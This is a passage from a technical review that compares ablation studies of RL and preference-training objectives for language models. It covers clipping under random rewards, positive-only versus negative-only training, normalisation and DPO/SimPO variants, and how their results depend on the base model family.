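Their own measurements also show that clipping can matter even when it is rare. Entropy fell steadily during clipped training and rose when they removed the clip, so clipping one token in a thousand was enough to reverse the trend. This agrees with Park and colleagues, and with the rise in token probabilities that Shao and colleagues saw. Chen and colleagues also show mathematically that without clipping, entropy can rise or fall depending on how unevenly the model spreads its probability at the start. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 358 of the 500 questions they sampled met the condition for a rise.

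The papers still disagree about how falling entropy affects accuracy. Park and colleagues call it the consistent driver of training with random rewards, but Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve while entropy rose. When they trained the same model with clipping enabled, using harder questions from past AIME exams, entropy collapsed and accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Lower entropy should help a model when its most likely answers are right, but these results suggest that accuracy can also improve in other ways.

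### A distilled Llama model also gained

Chen and colleagues also trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B with random rewards. DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning a Llama model on reasoning traces from its much larger R1 model. Without the clip, the Llama model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and the score fell sharply. With the clip, the model also improved, and Chen and colleagues describe the gain as comparable to those on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

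The collapse shows why removing a term doesn't always give researchers a clean comparison. The clip is meant to prevent oversized updates, and a model that writes long answers may need it. A researcher would have concluded at step 100 that the model did well without the clip, and soon after step 150 that it needed one.

The gain weakens the idea that random rewards work only on Qwen. The ordinary Llama models in the earlier panel didn't benefit from random rewards, but this Llama model, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces, did. A model's earlier training may therefore matter more than its family. The comparison is loose because a different team ran this experiment, using a different prompt and allowing answers of up to 8,192 tokens. If that limit cut off some answers, training could have raised the score simply by making answers shorter.

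Chen and colleagues also use this model to argue that contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in the training data, doesn't explain the gains. But their main text says that both its underlying Llama model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, while an appendix lists Llama among the uncontaminated families. If the main text is right, a gain on this model can't rule contamination out. They also note that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated, didn't gain as much. That suggests contamination isn't sufficient for a large gain, but it could still contribute to one.

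### The reward-misalignment model

If the clip provides no useful signal, something else has to explain why accuracy rises. Chen and colleagues propose a model based on how often random rewards mislabel answers. They argue that mislabelling harms stronger models less, which makes them more likely to improve.

Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ answers to a question are correct. With correct rewards, each correct answer scores 1 and the group mean is $n/G$. Adding up reward minus mean over the correct answers gives the ideal signal:

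$$
S_{\text{ideal}} = n\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right)=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}
$$

Random rewards produce some other total, $S$, because they reward some wrong answers and miss some right ones. Chen and colleagues define the damage as $\Delta = S_{\text{ideal}} - S$ and prove that

$$
\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}
$$

The expected damage equals the ideal signal, so the expected signal under random rewards is zero for any $n$. With 8 correct answers out of 16, the ideal signal is 4 and random rewards remove 4 on average. With 14 correct, both figures are 1.75. The stronger model loses less only because its ideal signal is smaller, and on average random rewards push neither model towards correct answers.

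The formula is also symmetrical. A model with 2 correct answers out of 16 has the same expected damage and variance as one with 14, so stronger models suffer less only above 50% accuracy. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for a strong model, more of the damage comes from groups where the unrewarded correct answers outnumber the rewarded wrong ones. This changes how the damage is divided up, but the total still cancels the ideal signal.

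The model predicts that training is least stable when half the answers are correct, because the variance is largest there. Chen and colleagues observed smoother training when starting accuracy was near 70% than when it was near 50%. This matches the predicted direction, but moving from 50% to 70% reduces the standard deviation by only about 8%, which seems too little to explain the substantially larger swings they describe.

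Stronger models may still gain more from random rewards. The distilled Llama model did better than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and it made early gains on the hard AIME questions where Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress. The evidence for this pattern is experimental, and the misalignment model doesn't explain it.

### Seeds and settings before base models

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
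|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Accuracy with the clip | Consistent gains | Up or down, depending on the seed | Some runs gained, others declined |
| Accuracy without the clip | No gain on average, large differences between seeds | Flat (RLOO and REBEL) | Runs often improved |

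Oertell and colleagues also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, a quarter of what the model can handle, so their runs differ from the others in at least four settings. Chen and colleagues say the results in these papers are not directly comparable.

The other two set-ups are much closer, and the only difference Chen and colleagues identify is the prompt. They say Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, but Shao and colleagues report using Qwen's official system prompt, which contains that instruction. Checking the released code to see which prompt the model received would be a good first step toward resolving the dispute.

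Chance could also account for part of the disagreement. In the runs that Chen and colleagues describe, a model tends either to reach about 70% or to fail to improve, so the average depends heavily on how many runs succeed. Suppose five of six clipped runs succeed and only three of six unclipped runs do. If clipping had no effect on the odds of success, a gap at least that large would still occur about half the time.

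A better design would remove some of this noise. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses random rewards to study what models can already do, compares pairs of learners that receive identical answers and identical random rewards. Chance differences in the answers or rewards therefore can't explain a difference between the learners. Researchers could test the clip the same way, by training clipped and unclipped copies of a model on one stored set of answers and rewards. This would isolate the clip's direct effect, but it would miss what happens in ordinary training, when each copy learns from its own answers.

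Three teams disagree about the clip's effect on a single model, so comparing its effect on Qwen and Llama now would add the differences between models to an unsettled result. The team should first fix the prompt, answer length, learning rate and number of updates per batch, then repeat the runs with and without clipping on one model until the average effect is stable. It should also record how often the clip acts, because removing the clip can't show much on a base model where it rarely acts.

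## Ablating the positive, negative and normalisation terms

With correct rewards, training makes right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely. Zhu and colleagues separated the two effects by training one copy of a model only on its right answers (positive-only training) and another only on its wrong ones (negative-only training). Negative-only training worked well on their Qwen models, but in a later repeat it did not improve either Qwen or Llama on most logic puzzles. The effects of ablating smaller parts of the objective, such as reward normalisation, also vary with the base model, although most of the evidence comes from Qwen.

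### Two losses with the same exact gradient

Zhu and colleagues give each right answer a reward of +1 and each wrong answer −1. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers question $x$ with $y$, the loss for each question splits into

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}=-\sum_{y\ \text{right}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}=\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)
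$$

Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}$ raises the total probability of right answers, and minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}$ lowers the total probability of wrong ones. The two totals add to 1, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = 1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}$. Because the losses differ only by a constant, they have the same gradient. If a model could train on every possible answer at once, weighted by its probability, positive-only and negative-only training would be identical.

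In practice, positive-only and negative-only training differ because the model trains on a small sample of answers. Zhu and colleagues drew eight per question and made several updates before drawing new ones. If the model always gets a question right, negative-only training makes no update on it, while positive-only training keeps reinforcing whichever right answers were sampled, which narrows the model's output. If the model always gets the question wrong, positive-only training makes no update, and negative-only training makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and mostly makes other wrong answers more likely. Which method works better should depend on how often the base model answers correctly.

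### Where the probability goes after a penalty

Zhu and colleagues also worked out what happens at a single token. Let $z_v$ be the model's raw score for token $v$ and $\pi_v$ the token's probability. If the model wrote token $y$, one step of training changes the scores in proportion to

$$
\begin{cases}
+\pi_y(1-\pi_y) & \text{for } v=y\\
-\pi_v\,\pi_y & \text{for } v\neq y
\end{cases}
\quad\text{(right answer)}\qquad
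\begin{cases}
-\pi_y(1-\pi_y) & \text{for } v=y\\
+\pi_v\,\pi_y & \text{for } v\neq y
\end{cases}
\quad\text{(wrong answer)}
$$

After a wrong answer, each of the other tokens gets a boost in proportion to the probability it already had. The table shows this for two invented models with a vocabulary of four tokens. Both gave the same wrong token a probability of 0.5 and have just written it, but they spread the remaining probability differently. The step size is 1.

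| Token | Model A, before | Model A, after | Model B, before | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong token the model wrote | 0.500 | 0.397 | 0.500 | 0.397 |
| Right token | 0.400 | 0.498 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Second wrong token | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.400 | 0.498 |
| Third wrong token | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.085 |

The penalty removes about 10 percentage points of probability from the wrong token in both models. Nearly all of that probability moves to the right token in model A, but in model B nearly all of it moves to another wrong token, and the right token gains less than a tenth of a point. The penalty term and the update are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the base models' existing probabilities.

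Zhu and colleagues list some advantages of this kind of update. The factor $1-\pi_y$ protects tokens whose probability is already close to 1, such as ordinary grammatical words, even when they occur in a wrong answer. Updates also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. An entropy bonus, the more usual way to keep output varied, does not protect high-probability tokens because it lowers their probability and raises that of implausible ones.

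They also argue that negative-only training preserves plausible alternatives, which is often true, but not always. Suppose the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.10, one alternative 0.80 and another 0.10. After the same step, the favourite rises to 0.818 and the third token falls to 0.095. The third token wasn't penalised, but it became less likely because its score rose less than the favourite's. If the favourite is also wrong, the penalty has made the model more confident in an error.

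The loss Zhu and colleagues trained with divides by the token's old probability, as GRPO does. At the first update on a batch, this cancels the factor $\pi_y$, so rare tokens get larger updates than the formulas imply. The cancellation doesn't change how the probability is split among the other tokens.

### Positive-only training on two Qwen models

Zhu and colleagues trained on the 7,500 problems in MATH's training set. The table gives their percentage scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

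| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Negative-only training came within a point of GRPO on MATH at pass@1 without reinforcing any right answers, and it preserved the untrained model's pass@256. Positive-only training raised pass@1 by 10.9 points but lowered pass@256 by 5.7. On MATH it already trailed the untrained model at four attempts, 81.6% to 83.7%. Entropy dropped quickly during positive-only training and stayed close to its starting level during negative-only training, which fits the narrowing described above. The 10-point AIME gap at pass@256 is only three questions out of 30.

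Qwen3-4B has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode switched off. Negative-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% that the model scores with thinking switched on. Positive-only training brought no improvement and clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC. Their explanation is that positive-only training strengthens the model's most common behaviour, here answering without much reasoning, and so suppresses a better behaviour that it already has.

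The two models come from the same developer, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B is only pretrained, while Qwen3-4B has already been fine-tuned. Qwen3-4B is also an unusual test because training mainly had to enable in one mode an ability that the model already showed in the other.

GRPO had a small KL penalty and normalised its rewards, while the positive-only and negative-only runs had neither. Normalisation would have broken those runs, because every reward in a positive-only batch is +1 and subtracting the mean leaves zero. The gap between negative-only training and GRPO therefore reflects the combined effect of removing the positive term, the KL penalty and normalisation. The gap between positive-only and negative-only training doesn't have this problem, but those two runs learn from different numbers of answers. At the start, a model that is right 63% of the time gives positive-only training nearly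 twice as many answers to learn from as negative-only training, while a weak model gives negative-only training more.

Zhu and colleagues report that negative-only training noticeably lowers performance if it continues for hundreds of steps. Keeping the positive term at a tenth of its usual weight avoided this decline and gave 76.6% at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256 on MATH. This suggests that the positive term helps somewhat even on a strong Qwen model, and that a short ablation could miss this benefit.

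Zhu and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 version adds Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the abstract, they report for all three models together that negative-only training improves on the base model at every $k$ up to 256. They give no separate figure for Llama there, so readers can't tell from the abstract whether the effect was as large as on Qwen.

### The repeat on Qwen2.5 and Llama

Haoze Wu et al. give separate scores for the same Llama model and for the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-7B. They used DAPO as the full method and removed either the right or the wrong answers from its updates. Each run lasted 300 steps. They trained on DeepScaleR for mathematics and on SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of automatically generated logic puzzle, for other reasoning.

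| Score (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Full DAPO | 71.0 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 21.0 |
| Negative-only | 68.7 | 36.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Positive-only | 70.3 | 35.7 | 24.8 | 13.0 |
| Negative-only minus positive-only | −1.6 | +1.2 | −23.3 | −13.0 |

On MATH-500 the contrast has opposite signs on the two models, but sampling error can easily explain this without any base-model dependence. With 500 questions, each contrast has a standard error of about 3 points if the scores are independent. The two contrasts differ by 2.8 points, and the standard error of that difference is 4.2 points.

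This doesn't establish that the two halves work equally well on Llama. The 95% interval for Llama's contrast runs from about −4.8 to +7.2 points, and the whole DAPO run gained only 6.1 points, so one half could produce nearly all of the gain without this experiment detecting it. The Qwen result is more informative, because DAPO gained 30.2 points and each half alone achieved over 90% of that.

The puzzle results are much clearer. Positive-only training achieved 57% of DAPO's gain on Qwen and 60% on Llama, while negative-only training achieved none of it on either. Even if the SynLogic test had only 100 questions, the standard errors would be about 4.5 points for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama, so the contrasts would be about five and four standard errors from zero. Each condition has only one score, but differences between training runs would have to be very large to explain both contrasts.

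So the effect changed with the task, in the same direction on both models. The other puzzle benchmarks show this within a single model. Before training, Llama solved 60.4% of the Operation questions in KOR-Bench, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Negative-only training raised this to 67.2% and positive-only training to 69.2%. In the benchmark's Puzzle category, Llama started at 2.0%, stayed there with negative-only training and rose to 12.0% with positive-only training. The scores are all multiples of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions per category. With that many questions, the 2-point difference between the two methods on Operation could be chance, but the 10-point difference on Puzzle is too large for that.

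This matches the invented example, where a penalty helped only the model that already gave the right token a good share of its probability. Haoze Wu et al. offer a similar explanation and use pass@k before training to predict where negative-only training will work. They also found that entropy stayed high during negative-only training on the puzzles, so varied output alone did not lead the models to correct solutions. Their account fits Llama on mathematics less well. They class it as a weak pairing of model and task, where negative-only training should bring no noticeable improvement, yet Llama gained slightly more from negative-only training than from positive-only training.

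A difference in method may have contributed to the failure on puzzles. Zhu and colleagues penalised every wrong answer, including those to questions where all eight attempts failed. Haoze Wu et al. say that they kept DAPO's other settings, which include normalising rewards within each group, so a group with no right answer gives no signal. Early in the puzzle training, a batch often contained very few questions with both right and wrong answers, so Wu et al. duplicated those questions to fill it. This left negative-only training with few wrong answers to learn from. A rerun with a plain reward of −1 for wrong answers would show whether this mattered, though the penalties might still only move the models between wrong solutions.

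### Removing the standard deviation

Normalisation changes how much each question contributes. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a share $p$ of right answers, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing by it multiplies the signal by

$$
\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}
$$

This factor is 2 when half the answers are right, 3.3 when 90% are right and 10 when 99% are right. It is just as large when nearly all the answers are wrong. The effect of removing the division should therefore depend on the base model's success rate on the training questions and change as the model improves.

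Liu and colleagues tested this in *Part I*, their comparison of techniques on Qwen3, using a standard deviation taken over the whole batch. They used two training sets of 5,000 questions each, an easy one made up largely of grade-school problems and a hard one. On the easy set, the rewards soon became nearly identical, so the standard deviation shrank. Dividing by this small number made the updates too large, and removing the division made training more stable and improved accuracy. On the hard set, the standard deviation stayed fairly high, and training worked about equally well with or without the division.

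Liu and colleagues' advice about datasets also depends on the model, because a dataset that is easy for one model can be harder for another. Grade-school problems that Qwen3 solves almost every time might keep a weaker model's success rate near 50%, where the division does little harm. A team that repeats this ablation on another model family should compare success rates during training as well as final scores.

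They also kept the group's own mean and compared computing the standard deviation over each group with computing it over the whole batch. Using the whole batch worked better on both Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. Because every question is then divided by the same number, questions the model has almost mastered no longer get extra weight.

*Clipping Bottleneck* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, removed normalisation and used raw rewards of +1 and −1. Averaged over three runs, the best score on AIME 2024 was about 38%, compared with about 37% for standard DAPO. Multiplying each advantage by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 also made almost no difference. The team concluded that the size of the updates does not limit performance. But the unnormalised version reached its best score at step 280 and DAPO at step 140, so a team that could train for only 140 steps might have judged normalisation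 useful.

Using raw rewards also removes the subtraction of the mean. That subtraction makes the total push towards right answers equal the total push away from wrong ones in every group. Without it, when two answers out of eight are right, the penalties outweigh the rewards by three to one. On a weak base model, this brings training close to the negative-only version that failed on puzzles, so the Qwen result gives little reason to expect that removing normalisation would be harmless on such a model.

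### Averaging the loss over answers or tokens

GRPO gives each answer equal weight, while DAPO gives each token equal weight, so long answers count for more under DAPO. If a model writes a right answer of 200 tokens and a wrong one of 1,800, each gets half the weight under GRPO, but the wrong answer gets 90% under DAPO.

This choice therefore also shifts the balance between the positive and negative terms, and the size of the shift depends on how long the model's right and wrong answers are. Liu and colleagues show an example of a weak model that reached the right answer and then kept writing until it hit the length limit. For such a model, token-level averaging would give a large share of the weight to the useless text after the solution.

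Liu and colleagues compared token-level and answer-level averaging on the pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. With token-level averaging, the pretrained-only version learned faster and reached higher peak accuracy, especially when the training questions were difficult. The instruction-tuned version learned faster and finished with higher accuracy on most datasets when answer-level averaging was used. The researchers suggest that the instruction-tuned model already reasons in a stable way, so giving every token equal weight brings no benefit and may do harm.

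The evidence is again a set of accuracy curves, and the two rules are especially hard to compare on the instruction-tuned version. In the baseline runs, training raised the accuracy of instruction-tuned models by only about 2%, so any difference between the rules is probably small. Distinguishing it from ordinary variation between runs would require several seeds.

### Raising the upper clip limit

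Raising the upper clip limit from 0.20 to 0.28 helped only the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Liu and colleagues attribute the weak response of the pretrained-only models partly to how rarely clipping occurred in them, on about 0.3% of tokens. That can't be the full explanation, because clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens in the random-reward experiments and still changed whether entropy rose or fell.

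They also looked at which tokens the clip blocked. A limit of 0.20 often blocked connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which tend to open a new step in the reasoning. A limit of 0.28 blocked tokens less often, and these were mostly common words such as "is" and "the". This may explain why a model with good alternative lines of reasoning would benefit from the higher limit. A model without them could start new steps more freely but would have little useful reasoning to put in them.

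The best setting varied even between two instruction-tuned models. When Liu and colleagues tried limits from 0.20 to 0.32, Qwen3-4B improved steadily up to 0.32, while Qwen3-8B did best at 0.28. They suggest that the smaller model may follow a scaling law, but its best limit was the highest they tried, so performance could rise or fall beyond it. Two models are also too few to separate an effect of size from chance. Comparing only 0.20 and 0.28 can understate how much a model gains from a higher limit.

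*Clipping Bottleneck*, by the Qwen Pilot Team, tested a more selective change. It randomly kept some of the tokens that narrowly exceeded the limit, instead of raising the limit for every token. This raised the best AIME 2024 score from about 37% to about 40% over three runs, a gain of slightly less than one question out of 30. The team also tested the method on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters and reports consistent gains, but all the models were from Qwen.

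### What a one-family study can show

Token-level averaging had opposite effects on the two versions of Qwen3-8B, which suggests that results from one model family can be enough to refute general advice. Because the two versions share their pretraining, differences in pretraining data can't explain this, and the most likely cause is their later training. That training could differ in several ways, since a developer's fine-tuning can include worked examples, reinforcement learning and text from larger models.

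*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeats positive-only and negative-only training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B-Base and a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning traces. These models provide a better test of how specialised training changes the effect than two sizes of the same model would. But all three descend from Qwen, so a shared trait, such as heavy exposure to mathematics, could produce the same result in each.

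A study of one model family can't show how much an effect varies between families, however many sizes and versions it includes. This limits how far we can generalise the results for the recipe that Liu and colleagues recommend for pretrained-only models, which combines token-level averaging with a group mean and a batch-level standard deviation. The recipe beat both GRPO and DAPO on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, so it is a sensible first choice for Qwen3, but it is untested on OLMo or Llama.

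A more recent experiment with wrong answers included a second model family. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models: two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained the models further on pairs of right and wrong answers, varying the source of the wrong answers. Some were ordinary failed attempts, and others came from a model they had trained to write convincing reasoning with a false conclusion.

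Using the convincing wrong answers was the only approach that improved the average score over GRPO alone on all three models. The improvement was modest, at about 2 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across seven benchmarks. Di and colleagues changed the content of the wrong answers but kept the negative term, so their result doesn't show whether that term helps Llama as much as Qwen. It does show that the kind of wrong answer matters, and in an ordinary RLVR run the base model writes those answers.

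## Repeating ablations of preference objectives

Ablations of preference objectives such as DPO, which use pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also give different results on different models. For example, dividing each answer's score by its length improved DPO on one version of Mistral 7B and made it worse on another.

The evidence on preference objectives is much thinner than the evidence on RLVR. Shao and colleagues ran the same rewards on the same questions with ten base models. The preference studies below cover at most about five models, and two of them changed the training pairs along with the model. Many of their scores also come from a judge model instead of an answer key.

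### The DPO loss and its parts

Let $R(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the current model's probability for an answer $y$ to request $x$, divided by the reference model's. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, DPO minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log R(y_w)-\log R(y_l)]\big)
$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. As in GRPO, the reference model is usually the one training started from, and a larger $\beta$ generally keeps the trained model closer to it. The gradient is

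$$
\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,w\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]
$$

$$
w=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log R(y_l)-\log R(y_w)]\big)
$$

Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The weight $w$ shrinks towards 0 once the model has moved far enough in that direction on the pair.

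The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. If training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and that of the rejected answer by 30, the gap grows by 20 and the loss falls. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, call this likelihood collapse and list several remedies, most of which add a term that keeps the preferred answer's probability up.

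Researchers have varied four parts of this objective:

- The reference model, which they can drop so that the loss uses only the current model's probabilities.
- The push down on the rejected answer, which disappears if they train on preferred answers alone.
- Length normalisation, which divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. Standard DPO doesn't do this.
- The margin, a fixed amount $\gamma$ by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected one's. Standard DPO doesn't have this either.

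Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model and added length normalisation and a margin. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in an answer, their loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)
$$

### How the base model enters the loss

At the first DPO update, the current model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1 and $w$ is one half for every pair on every base model. SimPO has no reference model to cancel the differences between base models, so its weight depends on the base model from the start. The table shows this for one pair of answers and two invented base models, with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$.

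| Base model | Average log-probability per token, preferred | Average log-probability per token, rejected | First DPO weight | First SimPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | −1.2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| B | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Model B starts out favouring the rejected answer, so SimPO gives its update more weight than the other model's. DPO gives both models' updates the same weight at first, and afterwards the weight depends on how far each model has moved from its own starting point.

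Meng and colleagues show that the reference model also works as a margin. Rearranging the DPO loss gives

$$
-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\gamma_{\text{ref}}\Big)
$$

where $\gamma_{\text{ref}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$. The more strongly the base model already favours the preferred answer, the larger the gap DPO asks for. Removing the reference model therefore removes a different set of margins on each base model.

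The base model can also affect the training data. DPO can use a fixed set of pairs written by other models, so that every base model is trained on the same text. But many teams sample several answers from the model they are about to train and use a reward model to pick the best and worst, so changing the base model also changes the pairs.

### Length normalisation and the margin on Mistral

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on the pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned the pretrained-only versions on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, and then trained them on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. For the instruction-tuned versions, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but built new pairs from each model's own answers.

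Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. This is the share of 805 requests on which a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Starting model | Pairs | DPO | SimPO | SimPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pretrained-only | UltraFeedback | 15.1 | 21.5 | +6.4 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Its own answers | 26.8 | 32.1 | +5.3 |
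| Llama 3 8B, pretrained-only | UltraFeedback | 18.2 | 22.0 | +3.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | Its own answers | 40.3 | 44.7 | +4.4 |

SimPO as a whole was ahead every time. The ablations of its parts covered only the two Mistral models, and their results were less consistent. The next table gives each part's effect on the same win rate, in percentage points.

| Part | Mistral 7B, pretrained-only | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned |
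|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation in SimPO | +9.6 | +13.0 |
| Margin in SimPO | +4.7 | +1.2 |
| Length normalisation added to DPO | +5.9 | −5.1 |
| Margin added to DPO | +0.1 | −3.8 |

Length normalisation in DPO has opposite effects on the two models. Each score has a standard error of slightly more than 1 point, so the 11-point difference between the effects is more than four times its own standard error, not counting variation between training runs.

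Meng and colleagues attribute the reversal to the data. Preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback differ systematically in length, which a length correction can address, while the pairs sampled from the instruction-tuned model have similar lengths. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the model and the pairs changed together.

The margin's effect in SimPO is 3.5 points larger on the pretrained-only model than on the instruction-tuned one, a difference that could be due to chance. The ablation was also a much larger change for the pretrained-only model, because it cut the margin to zero from a tuned value of 1.6, compared with 0.3 for the instruction-tuned model.

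Removing length normalisation hurt SimPO on both models. Meng and colleagues found that it led to long, repetitive answers. On AlpacaEval 2, average length rose from 1,868 to 2,345 on the pretrained-only model. On the instruction-tuned model, it fell from 2,193 to 2,067, but the win rate dropped even more than on the pretrained-only model, so longer output can't fully explain the decline there.

### Lost maths ability on Llama 3 but not Gemma 2

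After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users reported that the models had become worse at other tasks. The team retrained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B at several learning rates, then applied SimPO to Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. In both cases, they sampled the responses for the preference pairs from the model itself and ranked them with the same reward model. GSM8K tests grade-school maths, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

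| Model | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Before SimPO | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

At the highest learning rate, Llama 3 lost 21 points on GSM8K, while Gemma 2 lost none. Meng and colleagues write that this suggests "an underlying property difference" between the two sets of checkpoints, but they do not identify it.

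The contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 depends on the learning rate. At half the highest rate, Llama 3 lost only 1.5 points, so a team that stopped there would have found little loss of maths accuracy in either model. Gemma 2 might also start to lose accuracy at a rate above those tested. The preference pairs could also explain the contrast, since each model learned from its own answers.

Llama 3 also lost accuracy after DPO. In a separate evaluation with worked examples in the prompt, its GSM8K score fell from 68.7% to 54.5% after DPO and to 55.7% after SimPO. Gemma 2 scored 88.5% after DPO, and the released SimPO version scored 88.0%. Preference training therefore affected maths very differently in the two models, though choosing SimPO over DPO changed the score by about a point or less in both.

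On other starting models, the choice of objective did matter for maths. With the preference pairs from the main experiment, SimPO scored 7.1 points below DPO on GSM8K for the pretrained-only Llama 3 and 0.9 points above it for the instruction-tuned version. These gaps differ by about three standard errors. However, Meng and colleagues selected the learning rate separately for each method and model, and the Llama 3 results above show that the learning rate can strongly affect GSM8K scores.

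Likelihood collapse may explain the contrast. A preferred and a rejected maths solution may differ by a single digit, so training that lowers the probability of the rejected one can easily lower the probability of the preferred one too. Tracking the probability of preferred answers on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, using the same pairs, would test this.

### Rankings of the variants

Liu, Fang and colleagues followed the same set-up for DPO and eight alternatives, including SimPO, on the same four Mistral and Llama starting models. They averaged scores on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following instead of measuring conversation. The table shows four of the nine methods.

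| Average score | Mistral 7B, pretrained-only | Llama 3 8B, pretrained-only | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.4 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 38.2 |
| SimPO | 26.4 | 34.7 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| SLiC-HF | 27.5 | 35.1 | 33.6 | 37.4 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 37.3 |

ORPO, which combines a comparison of the preferred and rejected answers with supervised training on the preferred one, ranked first on the pretrained-only Mistral and last on the instruction-tuned one. None of the nine methods improved the instruction-tuned Mistral. The survey's text ranks ORPO first on both pretrained-only models, but in its table SLiC-HF, whose loss also includes a supervised term, ranks higher on Llama 3.

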